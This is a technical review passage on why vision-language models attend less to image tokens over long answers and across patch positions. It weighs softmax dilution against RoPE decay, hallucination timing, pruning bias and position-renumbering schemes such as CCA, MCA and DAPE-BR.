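Like the bound in *RoFormer*, this one can be far above the quantity it limits, because $\beta$ is calculated as if every patch had the maximum score at the same time. For LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 patches, the bound would still allow the image 54% of the attention after 500 text tokens, even if the maximum mass of a patch were no higher than the average mass of a text token. In Yang and colleagues' captions, the image's average share across the eight models was 13.8% late in generation. The theorem implies that the share must eventually become small if the text stays relevant, but it doesn't determine how the share changes along the way.

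Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-VL-8B in their Blind Painter test. They asked the model to describe MSCOCO photographs in extreme detail, as if instructing a painter who could not see them. The task suits the test because a detailed description requires information from the image throughout. The measured share of attention on the image closely followed the $1/t$ line on logarithmic axes. The decline was strongest in layers 8 to 27 of the model's 36 layers, where the share started above 10% and dropped to almost nothing. In the first eight layers, it stayed below 5%.

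Huang and colleagues also plotted the ratio of text mass to image mass, which rose linearly at first and then levelled off at nearly 100. This plateau conflicts with the theorem's second assumption, because if $T$ stops growing while $t$ keeps rising, the average mass per text token approaches zero and no positive $\mu$ holds for arbitrarily long answers. They treat the plateau as a separate phase and attribute it to limits on how much text the model effectively attends to. One such limit would be that old text tokens lose mass as they get farther away, and whatever causes that loss could also reduce the mass on the image.

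### Comparing dilution with decay

Suppose the image and the prompt each have a mass of 1, so the image's attention share starts at 0.50, and each new answer token adds 0.01 to the text mass. After 512 tokens, the text mass is 6.12 and the image's share has fallen to 1/7.12, or 0.14, without any effect of position.

RoPE reduces the mass further. On the aligned curve with a base of 10,000, a query-key score that is 4 at distance zero falls by about 0.28 between distances 576 and 1,088, which multiplies the mass by $e^{-0.28}$, or 0.76.

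| | Image mass | Text mass | Image attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After 512 tokens, RoPE penalty only | 0.76 | 1 | 0.43 |
| After 512 tokens, dilution only | 1 | 6.12 | 0.14 |
| After 512 tokens, both | 0.76 | 6.12 | 0.11 |

Dilution causes most of the drop in the image's share of attention in this example, and the RoPE penalty lowers the share only from 0.14 to 0.11. The penalty of 0.76 applies to a patch near the top of a LLaVA-1.5 image, and patches nearer the query lose more. If every patch were aligned with the query in this way, the image's total mass would fall to about 0.57 and its share to 0.09. Dilution would still have the larger effect, since it divides the ratio of image mass to text mass by six.

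The numbers are illustrative, and which effect is stronger depends on them. If each new token added 0.001 instead of 0.01, dilution alone would lower the share from 0.50 to 0.40 and the RoPE penalty alone would lower it to 0.43, so the two effects would be about equally strong. The example also applies no RoPE penalty to the old text, although RoPE rotates text tokens too. The penalty would be close to zero in a head that relies on slowly rotating dimension pairs in a decoder with a large RoPE base.

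### Why a 1/t curve does not rule out RoPE

The scores in Huang and colleagues' theorem are products of queries and keys after rotation, so $V$ includes any effect RoPE has on the image. The proof holds whether $V$ stays constant or shrinks with distance, so their plot does not show that dilution, rather than RoPE decay, causes the fall in attention.

The shape of the curve also does little to separate dilution from rotary decay. Between answer tokens 100 and 1,000, a pure $1/t$ law reduces the share of attention to a tenth. For a patch 300 steps before the first answer token, with the same aligned score of 4 and a base of 10,000, RoPE would remove another 40% of its mass over that stretch, so its share would fall to 6% of the earlier value instead of 10%. On logarithmic axes, the slope would be about −1.2 instead of −1. Dilution alone gives a slope shallower than −1 until the text mass dominates,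 and at token 512 in the worked example the slope is about −0.7. Because these two departures from $1/t$ go in opposite directions, a mixture of both causes could look more like a $1/t$ law than dilution alone does.

The ratio of text mass to image mass has the same problem, since it rises whether the text mass grows or the image mass shrinks. Plotting the two masses separately, before the softmax combines them, would be more useful. If dilution is the only cause, the image mass should stay level while the text mass rises. A falling image mass would point to RoPE or changing queries, and the test with stored queries and keys would distinguish between them.

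Su, Wu and colleagues provide a decomposition that suggests another test. A head's output is a weighted average of two parts, one that it reads from the image and one that it reads from the text:

$$o = a\,\bar v + (1-a)\,\bar u$$

Here $a$ is the image attention share, $\bar v$ is the average of the image values weighted by attention within the image, and $\bar u$ is the same for text. With a fixed query, extra text lowers $a$ but leaves $\bar v$ unchanged, because every patch loses the same proportion of its weight. This dilution therefore cannot change which part of the image a head favours. A change of query can, and so can RoPE, because near and far patches lose different proportions of their weight.

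Some evidence suggests that the model does change which parts of the image it favours. *v1* (2025) used RefCOCO, a dataset in which the model has to describe one marked region so that a reader could pick it out. Two of the layers studied favoured the marked region at first. By the middle of the description, the average token in that region received only about 0.8 times as much attention as the average image token, a shift that dilution cannot produce. But a description such as "the man next to the red car" names the man first and the car afterwards, so the model may simply be attending to each object as it names it.

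Diffusion models fill in an answer of fixed length instead of extending it word by word, so researchers can study the effect of distance while the number of tokens competing for attention stays the same. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) found that attention to image tokens in these models also tends to fall with distance, on a sample of ten images with 64-token answers. Growing text cannot explain that decline, but image content might, because patches at different distances show different parts of the picture.

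For ordinary decoders, Chen and colleagues keep the text but hold its distance from the image constant. The reverse experiment would remove text and keep the position indices. Yang and colleagues' method comes close to this in the Qwen models, because it merges old text entries while the query keeps its original index. In LLaVA, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP, merging also brings the image closer to the query, because the query gets a smaller index when the text shrinks. A gain in those models therefore can't be attributed to reduced dilution alone.

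### Invented objects tend to come late

Yang and colleagues also linked the fall in image attention to hallucination. They used the CHAIR word list to label each object mention in the captions as real or hallucinated. In all eight models, the hallucinated mentions came later than the real ones in the same caption, by 4.8% to 21.8% of the caption's length. Image attention was also lower at the hallucinated mentions, but the difference ranged from practically nothing (0.1%) to 9.7% depending on the model.

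The link between low attention to the image and hallucinated objects is a correlation, and position in the caption is an obvious common cause. A person describing a kitchen mentions the table and the stove first, and gets to the small, half-hidden and doubtful things only if they have to keep going for another hundred words. A model asked for a detailed description is in the same situation, so its later mentions would be less reliable even if its attention never changed. Attention also falls over the caption for all kinds of words, so late mentions will have lower attention whether or not they are wrong. Showing that attention matters beyond position would require comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same point in the caption, preferably objects of similar size and frequency.

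Low attention to the image appears to be a weak warning sign of hallucination, judging by a second set of figures from the same experiment. Averaged over the eight models, the image attention share was 20.0% when a model named a real object and 17.8% when it began to name a hallucinated one. The average over all words was 17.9% early in the caption and 13.8% late. So a model typically attends more to the image when it begins to name a hallucinated object than when it writes an ordinary word late in the caption, probably because nouns depend on the image more than words like "the" and "of" do. Yang and colleagues found that 55.6% of the text tokens that attended least to the image were function words or punctuation marks, and only 4.2% were nouns for real objects. In addition, 42% of the hallucinations occurred in the first half of the answer, before most of the decline in attention.

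The relation between attention and error also depends on the task. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested three reasoning models on three sets of questions, with the regions of each image that contained the necessary evidence marked by hand. On HallusionBench, which includes pictures altered to mislead the model, wrong answers had lower image attention than right ones from the beginning of the reasoning, so the growing text cannot have caused that initial gap. On MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems with diagrams, wrong answers began with more attention to the image than right ones and fell below them only later.

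### Perhaps the model has already read the image

The fall in attention to the image may be harmless. A person who copies the lengths and angles from a diagram can finish the problem without looking at the diagram again. Similarly, a model might write details from the image into its answer, and later tokens would attend to that text. Even tokens that don't mention the image can carry visual information in their vectors, as Zhang and colleagues found for the question tokens in LLaVA. Attention to the image would then fall because the model can get the visual information it needs from text tokens.

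Sammani and Deligiannis tested this by deleting the image partway through an answer. At a chosen step, they removed the stored keys and values of all image tokens from every layer and let the model continue. The table shows some of their results as accuracy in percent. WeMath contains mathematics problems with pictures, and LogicVista contains visual logic puzzles.

| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Removed at step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
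|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Removing the image early hurt performance on the mathematics and logic problems, but removing it at step 200 usually had little effect. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same threshold of about 200 steps from a similar experiment with 300 questions per dataset.

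Some of the late results are less impressive than they look, because removal has no effect on an answer that has already ended. For InternVL3.5-8B on HallusionBench, accuracy after removal at step 200 was identical to the baseline, but the average share of the prompt saved was zero, excluding answers that had finished and answers that became longer. LogicVista is a better test because its answers are longer, and the largest Qwen model still lost 5.6 points there at step 200 and 4.0 at step 300. The HallusionBench result at step 50 is more convincing evidence for the benign reading, because more than half the answers were still being generated and accuracy did not drop.

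In this experiment the text tokens keep vectors that the model computed with access to the image, so they still carry visual information. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, ran a stricter version on QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model with 72 billion parameters. They discarded the stored vectors and had the model finish its answer without the image, using only the words of its own partial reasoning. They also excluded the 30.9% of MathVista questions that the model could answer from the question text alone. Removing the image early reduced accuracy by about 20 points. Removing it halfway through reduced accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, so by then the words contained nearly everything the model would use from the image.

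Sun and colleagues reject the benign reading. They call the phenomenon visual forgetting and say that the model relies too much on its own text. Their experiment can't decide between the two readings, because removing the image does no harm whether the model no longer needs it or needs it but has stopped using it. Deletion shows whether a model uses the image late in its answer. Testing whether it should use the image requires making it attend to the image again.

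*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) showed models the image again at regular intervals during reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, so the models had missed a little information that another look could supply. The cause of the decline in attention can't be inferred from this gain, because repeating the image both brings it closer to the current token and adds image tokens that compete for attention. In *VAPOR*, by contrast, each head of Qwen3-VL-8B reuses an old reading of the image until the head's estimated attention to the image passes a threshold or the reading gets too old. Average accuracy on eight image benchmarks rose from 67.6% to 68.5%, so most steps apparently do not need a fresh look.

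Raghu and Pandev argue against the benign reading on different grounds. Attention to the hand-marked evidence regions fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and by 91% in one of them. They conclude that attention is not just being harmlessly reshuffled. The result does show that models don't merely stop attending to irrelevant background, but a model that had already copied the evidence into text would also stop attending to those regions.

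Raghu and Pandev's results on errors are more telling. On MMMU_Pro, a set of expert-level science and engineering questions, two of the three models were wrong more often when they were confident and had paid little attention to the image. This did not happen on MathVista. For one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, they rejected the 5% of accepted answers with the lowest image attention and accepted others in their place. The error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 points on MMMU_Pro and rose by 1.9 points on MathVista. They describe their evidence as correlational, but the pattern makes sense if a model can stop attending to the image on algebra problems but not on others.

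A long caption probably needs the image throughout, because each new sentence has to add something the earlier ones did not contain. A geometry problem has only a few quantities to copy. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that captioning was highly sensitive to the removal of image tokens in the early layers, and that multi-token answers were more sensitive than single-token ones. However, that experiment removed the tokens at a certain layer rather than partway through the answer. A direct test for hallucination would delete the image tokens 200 steps into a detailed MSCOCO caption and score the rest with CHAIR. If the model invented no more objects than it does with the image tokens present, that would suggest it had already stopped using them by that point.

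## Whether patches early in the sequence are seen less well

The distance from an image patch to the question is easier to study than the distance that grows during an answer, because it stays fixed and can be tested with one-word answers. Raster order puts the top of the image farthest from the question. If RoPE weakens attention over distance, a model should miss more objects at the top than at the bottom. Xing and colleagues tested this prediction in the pilot experiment that began the debate over RoPE and object hallucination.

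### The pilot experiment

Two LLaVA models were trained, one with the image patches in raster order and the other with that order reversed, so that the top-left patch was nearest to the question and the bottom-right patch farthest away. Both went through LLaVA's usual two stages of training, except that the second stage was 20,000 steps with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

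They cut 3,000 labelled objects out of MSCOCO photographs and pasted each one onto a plain grey template at each of the 144 positions in a 12-by-12 grid. They asked both models whether the object was in the image and counted the correct answers for each position. The table shows the counts, out of 3,000, along the left and right edges of the grid.

| Row (from top) | Left edge, raster | Left edge, reversed | Right edge, raster | Right edge, reversed |
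|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,013 | 1,226 | 1,153 | 1,283 |
| 2 | 1,202 | 1,363 | 1,226 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 1,360 | 1,425 | 1,354 | 1,355 |
| 4 | 1,357 | 1,345 | 1,447 | 1,399 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,426 | 1,366 | 1,315 |
| 6 | 1,425 | 1,379 | 1,321 | 1,283 |
| 7 | 1,336 | 1,342 | 1,270 | 1,272 |
| 8 | 1,312 | 1,224 | 1,351 | 1,223 |
| 9 | 1,500 | 1,364 | 1,469 | 1,294 |
| 10 | 1,504 | 1,366 | 1,407 | 1,240 |
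| 11 | 1,426 | 1,294 | 1,388 | 1,238 |
| 12 | 1,196 | 1,135 | 1,154 | 1,091 |

The reversed model does better than the raster model in the top rows and worse in the bottom ones, as the hypothesis predicts. In the top-left corner, reversal added 213 correct answers, or 7 percentage points. Both models received the same objects in the same places, so the objects can't explain the difference. The order of the patches evidently matters, although some of the difference could be due to chance, since each order had only one training run.

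Within each model, the pattern is much less regular. Along the left edge, the raster model averages 1,307 correct answers in the upper half and 1,379 in the lower half, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Its count rises by 188 from row 8 to row 9, while chance would typically change a count by about 27. The reversed model's count also rises there, by 140, even though row 9 is farther from the question than row 8 in that model. Much of the unevenness therefore depends on where a patch is in the picture rather than where it is in the sequence.

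The bottom row fits the distance explanation worst. In the raster model, the bottom-right cell is the closest to the question and the top-right cell is more than 500 positions farther away, but their counts are 1,154 and 1,153. Reversal moves the bottom row from nearest to farthest. On the aligned curve with a base of 10,000, that row should then lose about three times as much attention score as row 9. Correct answers need not be proportional to attention scores, but the bottom row should still lose more of them than row 9. It lost 61 and 63 at its two edges, while row 9 lost 136 and 175.

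The test also doesn't measure object hallucination in the usual sense of reporting objects that aren't there. Every object asked about is in the image, so the right answer is always yes and every error is a missed object. Without questions about absent objects, the test can't show whether a model recognizes a dog more easily near the question or is more likely to answer yes when anything is pasted there. Even at one of its best positions, the raster model gave only 1,563 correct answers and missed nearly half the objects, apparently because an object cut out of its scene is hard to recognize anywhere on the template.

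### Attention with and without RoPE

Xing and colleagues also mapped the attention from question tokens to each image patch in LLaVA-1.5, averaged over 3,000 pairs of images and questions from the adversarial setting of POPE. With RoPE, attention declined from the lower right of the image to the upper left. When they left the rotation out, the upper-left patches no longer received less attention.

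These maps cover only the decoder's first layer, so they show less than the grids but isolate the effect of rotation better. Although the vision encoder has already let all the patches exchange information in both directions, the decoder computes its first-layer keys before its own attention moves any information between patches. The causal mask therefore cannot have given some of these keys more information than others. The queries and keys before rotation are also the same in both maps, so the difference between the maps is a direct effect of RoPE. This difference is the strongest evidence in the paper that rotation disadvantages early patches.

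It is unclear how far this extends to the rest of the decoder. Barbero and colleagues found that the fast dimension pairs in Gemma 7B were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers, so the first layer may be unusually sensitive to position. The maps also average over all heads, and they don't show whether the decline affects the answer.

### What reversal may change besides distance

The causal mask is one possible confound. If Xing and colleagues fed the patches to the decoder in reverse order, the top-left patch came last and could attend to all the others. If they reversed only the position indices, the mask stayed the same and the comparison is much cleaner. Their description of the order fits both readings, and they don't mention the mask in the appendix on the experiment.

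Even if the mask did change, its effect on this test is hard to predict. A patch at the end of the sequence can gather context from the whole picture, but most of the template is blank, so there is little context to gather. An object at the start also has an advantage, because every later patch can pick up information about it and pass it on to the question. Wu and colleagues described this indirect route, which would favour the patches farthest from the text.

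Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, tried to compare the mask's effect with that of RoPE's preference for nearby tokens. They moved a few patches that receive unusually high attention, typically three to five per image, to the front or the end of the image sequence. Patches moved to the front kept their original position indices, so that move took advantage of the mask and not RoPE. They found that moving patches to the front worked better overall, and concluded that the mask's effect outweighs RoPE's.

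The evidence that patches early in the sequence are seen less well is weak. In InternVL2.5-4B without retraining, front placement scored 3.1 points higher than end placement on MathVista, but the difference on four other benchmarks was at most 0.2 points. In models trained with the new arrangement, the gap on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, was 10.2 points for a decoder with three billion parameters but only 1.4 points for one with half a billion. The unmodified version of the larger model had scored below the smaller one on GQA, so its training may have been unrepresentative. Results for a handful of unusual patches are also a poor guide to how well the several hundred others are seen.

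What the models learned in training is another possible confound. A learned preference for nearby tokens can explain the flip, but a preference for the lower part of photographs can't, because both models trained on the same photographs and the advantage moved with the numbering. Vicuna was a language model before it was part of LLaVA, and it may have learned to favor nearby tokens because the nearest words in text are often the most useful. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the preference for later tokens to text training and next-token prediction, and argues that changing the position encoding cannot fully remove it. On this view, RoPE encodes how far away a patch is, but the trained weights determine how much that distance affects attention.

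Xing and colleagues' template may itself have drawn attention away from the pasted objects. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5 pads a photograph to make it square, the blank patches become attention sinks, which attract high attention despite having no content. That padding was the average colour of the images. Xing and colleagues filled their template with the average colour of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so it may have contained sinks that most of a normal photograph doesn't.

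A cleaner test would feed both models the patches in the same order with the same mask, and reverse only the position indices during training. It would include as many questions about absent objects as about present ones, use photographic backgrounds, and repeat the training several times. To separate the effect of RoPE's formula from that of learned preferences, the experimenter would also need a decoder that learned language with a different position encoding.

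### The same bias in token pruning

More evidence comes from pruning, which discards image tokens partway through the decoder to save computation. FastV, a widely used method, keeps the patches that receive the most attention from the last text token, so the patches it keeps show where attention is highest.

Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, applied it to a model with a Llama 2 decoder and discarded three-quarters of the patches after the third layer. The remaining patches were, on average, 80.7% of the way down the image. Keeping only the bottom quarter would have given 87.5%, so the selection was close to the most bottom-heavy possible. The bias was smaller when they pruned after layer 8, 16 or 24.

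Zhao, Yuan and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to LLaVA-1.5's attention along the image sequence. On POPE, with FastV's ranking, the curve gives the last patch about 2.6 times as much attention as the first. Pruning makes this bias much larger because it keeps only the top-ranked patches. In the curve fitted to survival, the last patch is kept about 15 times as often as the first.

Endo and colleagues attribute the bias against early patches to RoPE, and tested this by removing the rotation only from the step that ranks patches. The average score on four tests of locating objects rose from 5.9 to 16.7, which supports their explanation. But keeping evenly spaced patches, without using attention, scored 28.0. When Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tried the same change in LLaVA-1.5, the average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. That result doesn't rule out RoPE as the cause, because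 removing the rotation also removes position information that the heads may need, so the ranking can get worse even if the bias disappears.

Pathak and Han (2026), in *ASAP*, make the same diagnosis without that test. In one of their examples, FastV keeps the patches at the bottom of a picture of a parking lot, and the model misses a third car in the distance. They attribute the bias to RoPE because they say its formula penalizes distance, but this is true only for some queries and keys. Their remedy leaves RoPE in place and loosens the causal mask so that earlier patches can attend to later ones. With 128 patches kept in LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 53.05% to 56.28%. Since the remedy changed only the mask, the improvement is not evidence that RoPE caused the problem. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the pattern to RoPE decay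 and call it image alignment bias.

Attention doesn't always change steadily along the sequence of image tokens. *C^2ROPE* (2026), which studies models for three-dimensional scenes, reports that attention is concentrated in the lower right but is also high on the very first image tokens, which it interprets as attention sinks.

A large bias in attention may lower scores on common benchmarks only slightly. In Endo and colleagues' model, discarding three-quarters of the patches, mostly from the top, lowered the POPE score by only 4.8%. Removing the same patches before they reached the decoder made little further difference, so the remaining patches had not been relying on information passed to them from the discarded ones in the decoder's early layers. Many POPE questions can apparently be answered from a fraction of the image tokens, so POPE is an insensitive test of whether early patches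 are at a disadvantage.

### Newer models do not share one pattern

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, gave three models a blank white image and asked for a detailed description. Attention in LLaVA-1.5 rose along the raster order, as Xing and colleagues had found. In mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT, attention was high in seemingly arbitrary places. LLaVA-NeXT is a poor counterexample to the raster-order pattern because it encodes several views of a picture, so one spot in the image can occur at several points in the sequence. Still, the result shows that attention does not rise towards the lower right in every model.

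Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of accuracy in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. They arranged nine pictures in a 3-by-3 grid and asked whether any matched a caption. They did this for 10,000 captions and moved the matching picture through all nine positions. The averages below are percentages for each position, listed row by row.

| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
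| Gemma3n-E4B | 90.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

Three of the five models clearly do best in the top row, which is farthest from the question in raster order. Only Qwen2.5-VL shows the pattern that RoPE decay predicts. Raster distance is not the right measure for the two Qwen models, because they use multi-axis RoPE, where distance depends on rows and columns. The right answer is always yes, as in the pilot experiment.

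Zhu, Bai and colleagues conclude that RoPE decay is not responsible, and report that the pattern stayed much the same when they changed the image resolution. The resolution test is weaker evidence than it seems, because doubling every distance on the aligned curve lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the differences between patches unchanged.

Their own explanation is that the causal mask deprives early patches of context. This doesn't fit the table any better, since it also predicts that the top row should do worst. To support it, they tested a remedy that adds the average image vector to every patch. Accuracy rose and, in most models, became more even across positions, but the remedy included extra training that the original models did not receive.

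Other tests don't show a consistent preference for the bottom of the image. *CIVET* (2025) placed single objects at different points in a scene and found that Molmo recognized shape and colour least accurately in the top-right corner, but judged whether a surface was shiny more accurately near the centre. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) put two objects side by side, and open-source models tended to describe the left one first. A model tuned for Arabic did the same, so reading direction is probably not the cause. Distance is also an unlikely cause, because the left half of each row is slightly farther from the text than the right half.

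The clearest slopes towards the bottom of the image appear in LLaVA-1.5 and a model built on Llama 2, whose decoders both have a RoPE base of 10,000. A weaker slope in decoders with larger bases would fit the theory, but newer models also differ in training data, resolution and patch numbering. There is good evidence that early patches are at a disadvantage in the early layers of these older models, but this does not appear to be true of vision-language models with RoPE in general.

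### Why one-word answers cannot settle the question for captions

The pilot experiment uses one-word answers, like an ordinary POPE question, so it tests only the effect of distance within the prompt. Even a perfect result would not show whether RoPE makes a model attend less to an image as it generates a 500-token caption.

The same grid could also test that if an experimenter inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text between the template and the question and repeated the test at all 144 positions. To separate distance from softmax dilution, a second version would leave out the text but raise the question's position indices by 500. If the aligned curve is right, the second version should lower accuracy mainly at the bottom of the picture, where 500 extra steps are a large relative increase in distance, and the advantage of the lower rows should largely disappear.

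## Renumbering the image grid to bring patches closer to the text

If patches lose attention because they are far from the question, a designer can bring them closer by changing their position indices. Three schemes for LLaVA-1.5 shorten the distance by giving several patches the same index. Each also needs a new causal mask, because "attend only to earlier tokens" is ambiguous when two patches share an index.

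### Three ways to number the same grid

Xing and colleagues' own remedy, Concentric Causal Attention (CCA), numbers square rings from the edge of the picture to its centre. On a 6-by-6 grid, which raster order would number from 1 to 36, the result is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&1&1&1\\1&2&2&2&2&1\\1&2&3&3&2&1\\1&2&3&3&2&1\\1&2&2&2&2&1\\1&1&1&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and the question starts at 4. LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid has 12 rings, so 12 indices replace 576. The outermost ring has 92 patches and the innermost has 4. The first question token is 1 step from the centre and 12 from the edge, instead of up to 576 steps from a patch.

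The mask lets each patch attend to its own ring and to every ring outside it. Central patches can therefore attend to the whole picture, while patches on the edge can attend only to the edge. Xing and colleagues used this numbering in both of LLaVA's usual training stages, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 conversations.

In MCA-LLaVA, Zhao and colleagues count rows and columns from the nearest corner, starting at zero, and add the two counts:

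$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&2&2&1&0\\1&2&3&3&2&1\\2&3&4&4&3&2\\2&3&4&4&3&2\\1&2&3&3&2&1\\0&1&2&2&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

On the full grid, the sums run from 0 to 22, giving 23 indices. A patch attends to patches with the same or a lower index, so the four corners attend only to one another and the four central patches attend to every patch. This scheme was also used in both training stages.

The M in MCA stands for Manhattan distance, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two points. But the formula leaves out the absolute values, so steps in opposite directions cancel. The third patch in the top row and the third patch in the left column are four steps apart, but both have index 2, so RoPE treats the distance between them as zero. No scheme that gives each patch a single number could reproduce Manhattan distances across a grid.

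Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPE-BR*, measure how far each patch is from the bottom-right corner in three ways: in a straight line, in Manhattan steps, and by the larger of the row and column differences (Chebyshev distance). They average the three, rank the patches from farthest to nearest, and cut the ranking into groups of equal size, called shells. The top-left patch of the small grid is 5 rows and 5 columns from the corner, so its distances are 7.07, 10 and 5. The average, 7.36, is the largest in the grid and gives it rank 1. With four patches to a shell, the indices are

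$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&2&3&4\\1&2&3&4&5&5\\2&3&5&6&6&7\\2&4&6&7&8&8\\3&5&7&8&9&9\\4&6&7&8&9&9\end{bmatrix}$$

This version breaks ties in raster order and uses one index for every four patches, as the paper states. The paper's rounding formula would give one more shell, and its workflow diagram rescales the three distances before averaging them, which would change a few ranks. The full grid has 144 shells. Xie and colleagues chose that number because about a quarter of the positions in LLaVA-1.5 scored above 0.2 on a first-layer attention curve rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They don't explain why they used 0.2 as the threshold.

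The paper describes the mask inconsistently. The prose lets a patch attend to its own shell and the shells inside it, but the formula lets it attend to positions up to its own, which are the shells farther from the corner. The formula matches the ordinary direction of causal attention, so the table below uses it. DAPE-BR runs on LLaVA-1.5's existing weights without training.

| Scheme | Indices | Most patches on one index | Patch pairs the mask allows | Retrained? |
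|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 576 | 1 | 166,176 | – |
| CCA | 12 | 92 | 184,288 | Yes |
| MCA | 23 | 48 | 175,136 | Yes |
| DAPE-BR | 144 | 4 | 167,040 | No |

Based on the index grids, CCA allows 11% more attention pairs than raster order, counting each patch's attention to itself. The change is largest for patches that come first in raster order. The top-left patch can attend only to itself in raster order, but to all 92 patches of the outer ring under CCA. So if a renumbered model does better, the shorter distance to the text is only one possible reason.

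### The distance still grows with every answer token

Let $P$ be the highest image index, $p$ the index of a patch, and $T$ the number of tokens in the question and its markers. If the text continues from $P+1$, the distance from answer token $n$ to the patch is

$$P + T + n - p$$

Renumbering changes $P - p$, which does not depend on $n$. It therefore takes a constant off the distance to a given patch, and each new answer token still adds one. With the 20-token question from the earlier example, the distances are:

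| Scheme | Nearest patch, answer token 1 | Farthest patch, answer token 1 | Nearest patch, answer token 500 | Farthest patch, answer token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 21 | 596 | 520 | 1,095 |
| CCA | 21 | 32 | 520 | 531 |
| MCA | 21 | 43 | 520 | 542 |
| DAPE-BR | 21 | 164 | 520 | 663 |

The distance from the text to the nearest patch is the same in every scheme. CCA and MCA move the bottom-right corner farther away, because it is in the outer ring in CCA and has index 0 in MCA. Its distance from the first answer token grows from 21 steps to 32 in CCA and 43 in MCA.

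Starting closer can make the later fall steeper. On the aligned curve, 500 extra steps cost more for a patch that starts nearby. Suppose the question has 50 tokens and the RoPE base is 10,000. The following figures are a calculation from that curve, as fractions of the score at distance zero, for the top-left patch:

| Numbering | Distance at answer token 1 | Score | Distance at answer token 513 | Score |
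|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 626 | 0.24 | 1,138 | 0.17 |
| CCA | 62 | 0.49 | 574 | 0.25 |

The score falls by 0.24 under CCA and by 0.065 in raster order, so the drop is nearly four times as large under CCA. That ratio would be the same with a larger base. CCA's final score is still slightly above raster order's starting score, but its advantage shrinks. If the unrotated score is 4, CCA gives the patch 2.7 times as much weight as raster order does at the first answer token, relative to a token whose score is unchanged, and only 1.3 times as much 512 tokens later.

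The top-left patch gains more than most. Averaged over all 576 patches, the score on the same curve falls from 0.50 to 0.25 under CCA and from 0.32 to 0.21 in raster order, so the drop is about twice as large under CCA. If this curve described a real model, renumbering would raise attention to the image most at the start of a caption, where there are already fewer errors measured by CHAIR.

The result reverses for heads that rely on the slowest dimension pairs. The score of an aligned head that uses only the slowest quarter of its pairs falls from almost 1.00 to 0.96 under CCA, but from 0.95 to 0.85 in raster order. A slow cosine is nearly flat close to zero and gets steeper as the angle grows, so the score falls less when the starting distance is shorter. Because Barbero and colleagues' measurements suggest that slow pairs dominate in most layers, renumbering could make attention more or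 less durable, depending on which heads read the image. With a base of 500,000, the difference would be very small for these slow pairs.

Neither version of the calculation includes softmax dilution, which renumbering cannot prevent.

### What patches lose when they share an index

Xie and colleagues object that CCA discards information about where patches are. Patches on the same ring share an index even when they are at opposite ends of a row, 23 columns apart, so a text query can distinguish them only by their content. Yet a single step towards the centre changes the index. Xie and colleagues also point out that the few indices are used unevenly, with 92 patches on the first and 4 on the last.

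Much of this also applies to DAPE-BR. Its paper describes the method as measuring distances between pairs of patches and treating all directions alike, but the formula measures only the distance from one corner. The top-right and bottom-left patches of the small grid both have index 4, although they are as far apart as two patches can be. On the full grid, these two corners tie in the ranking, so their indices can differ by at most one.

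Xie and colleagues also object that an object lying across two rings gets two different position indices. Raster order does this to any object more than one patch tall, and there the indices differ by 24 from one row to the next. CCA and MCA lose the ability to distinguish distant patches, but the indices of adjacent patches never differ by more than one.

A control experiment suggests that a model can manage with very little position information in the indices. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing General Multimodal Capability of Vision-language Models with Pyramid-descent Visual Position Encoding*, trained LLaVA-1.5 with one index for all image tokens. On the position questions in MME, a general benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 141.67 out of 200, compared with 128.33 for raster order, but its total perception score was lower. The patch vectors presumably carry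 enough location information from the vision encoder for the model to answer simple questions. The control also changed the attention mask, since patches that share an index can all attend to each other.

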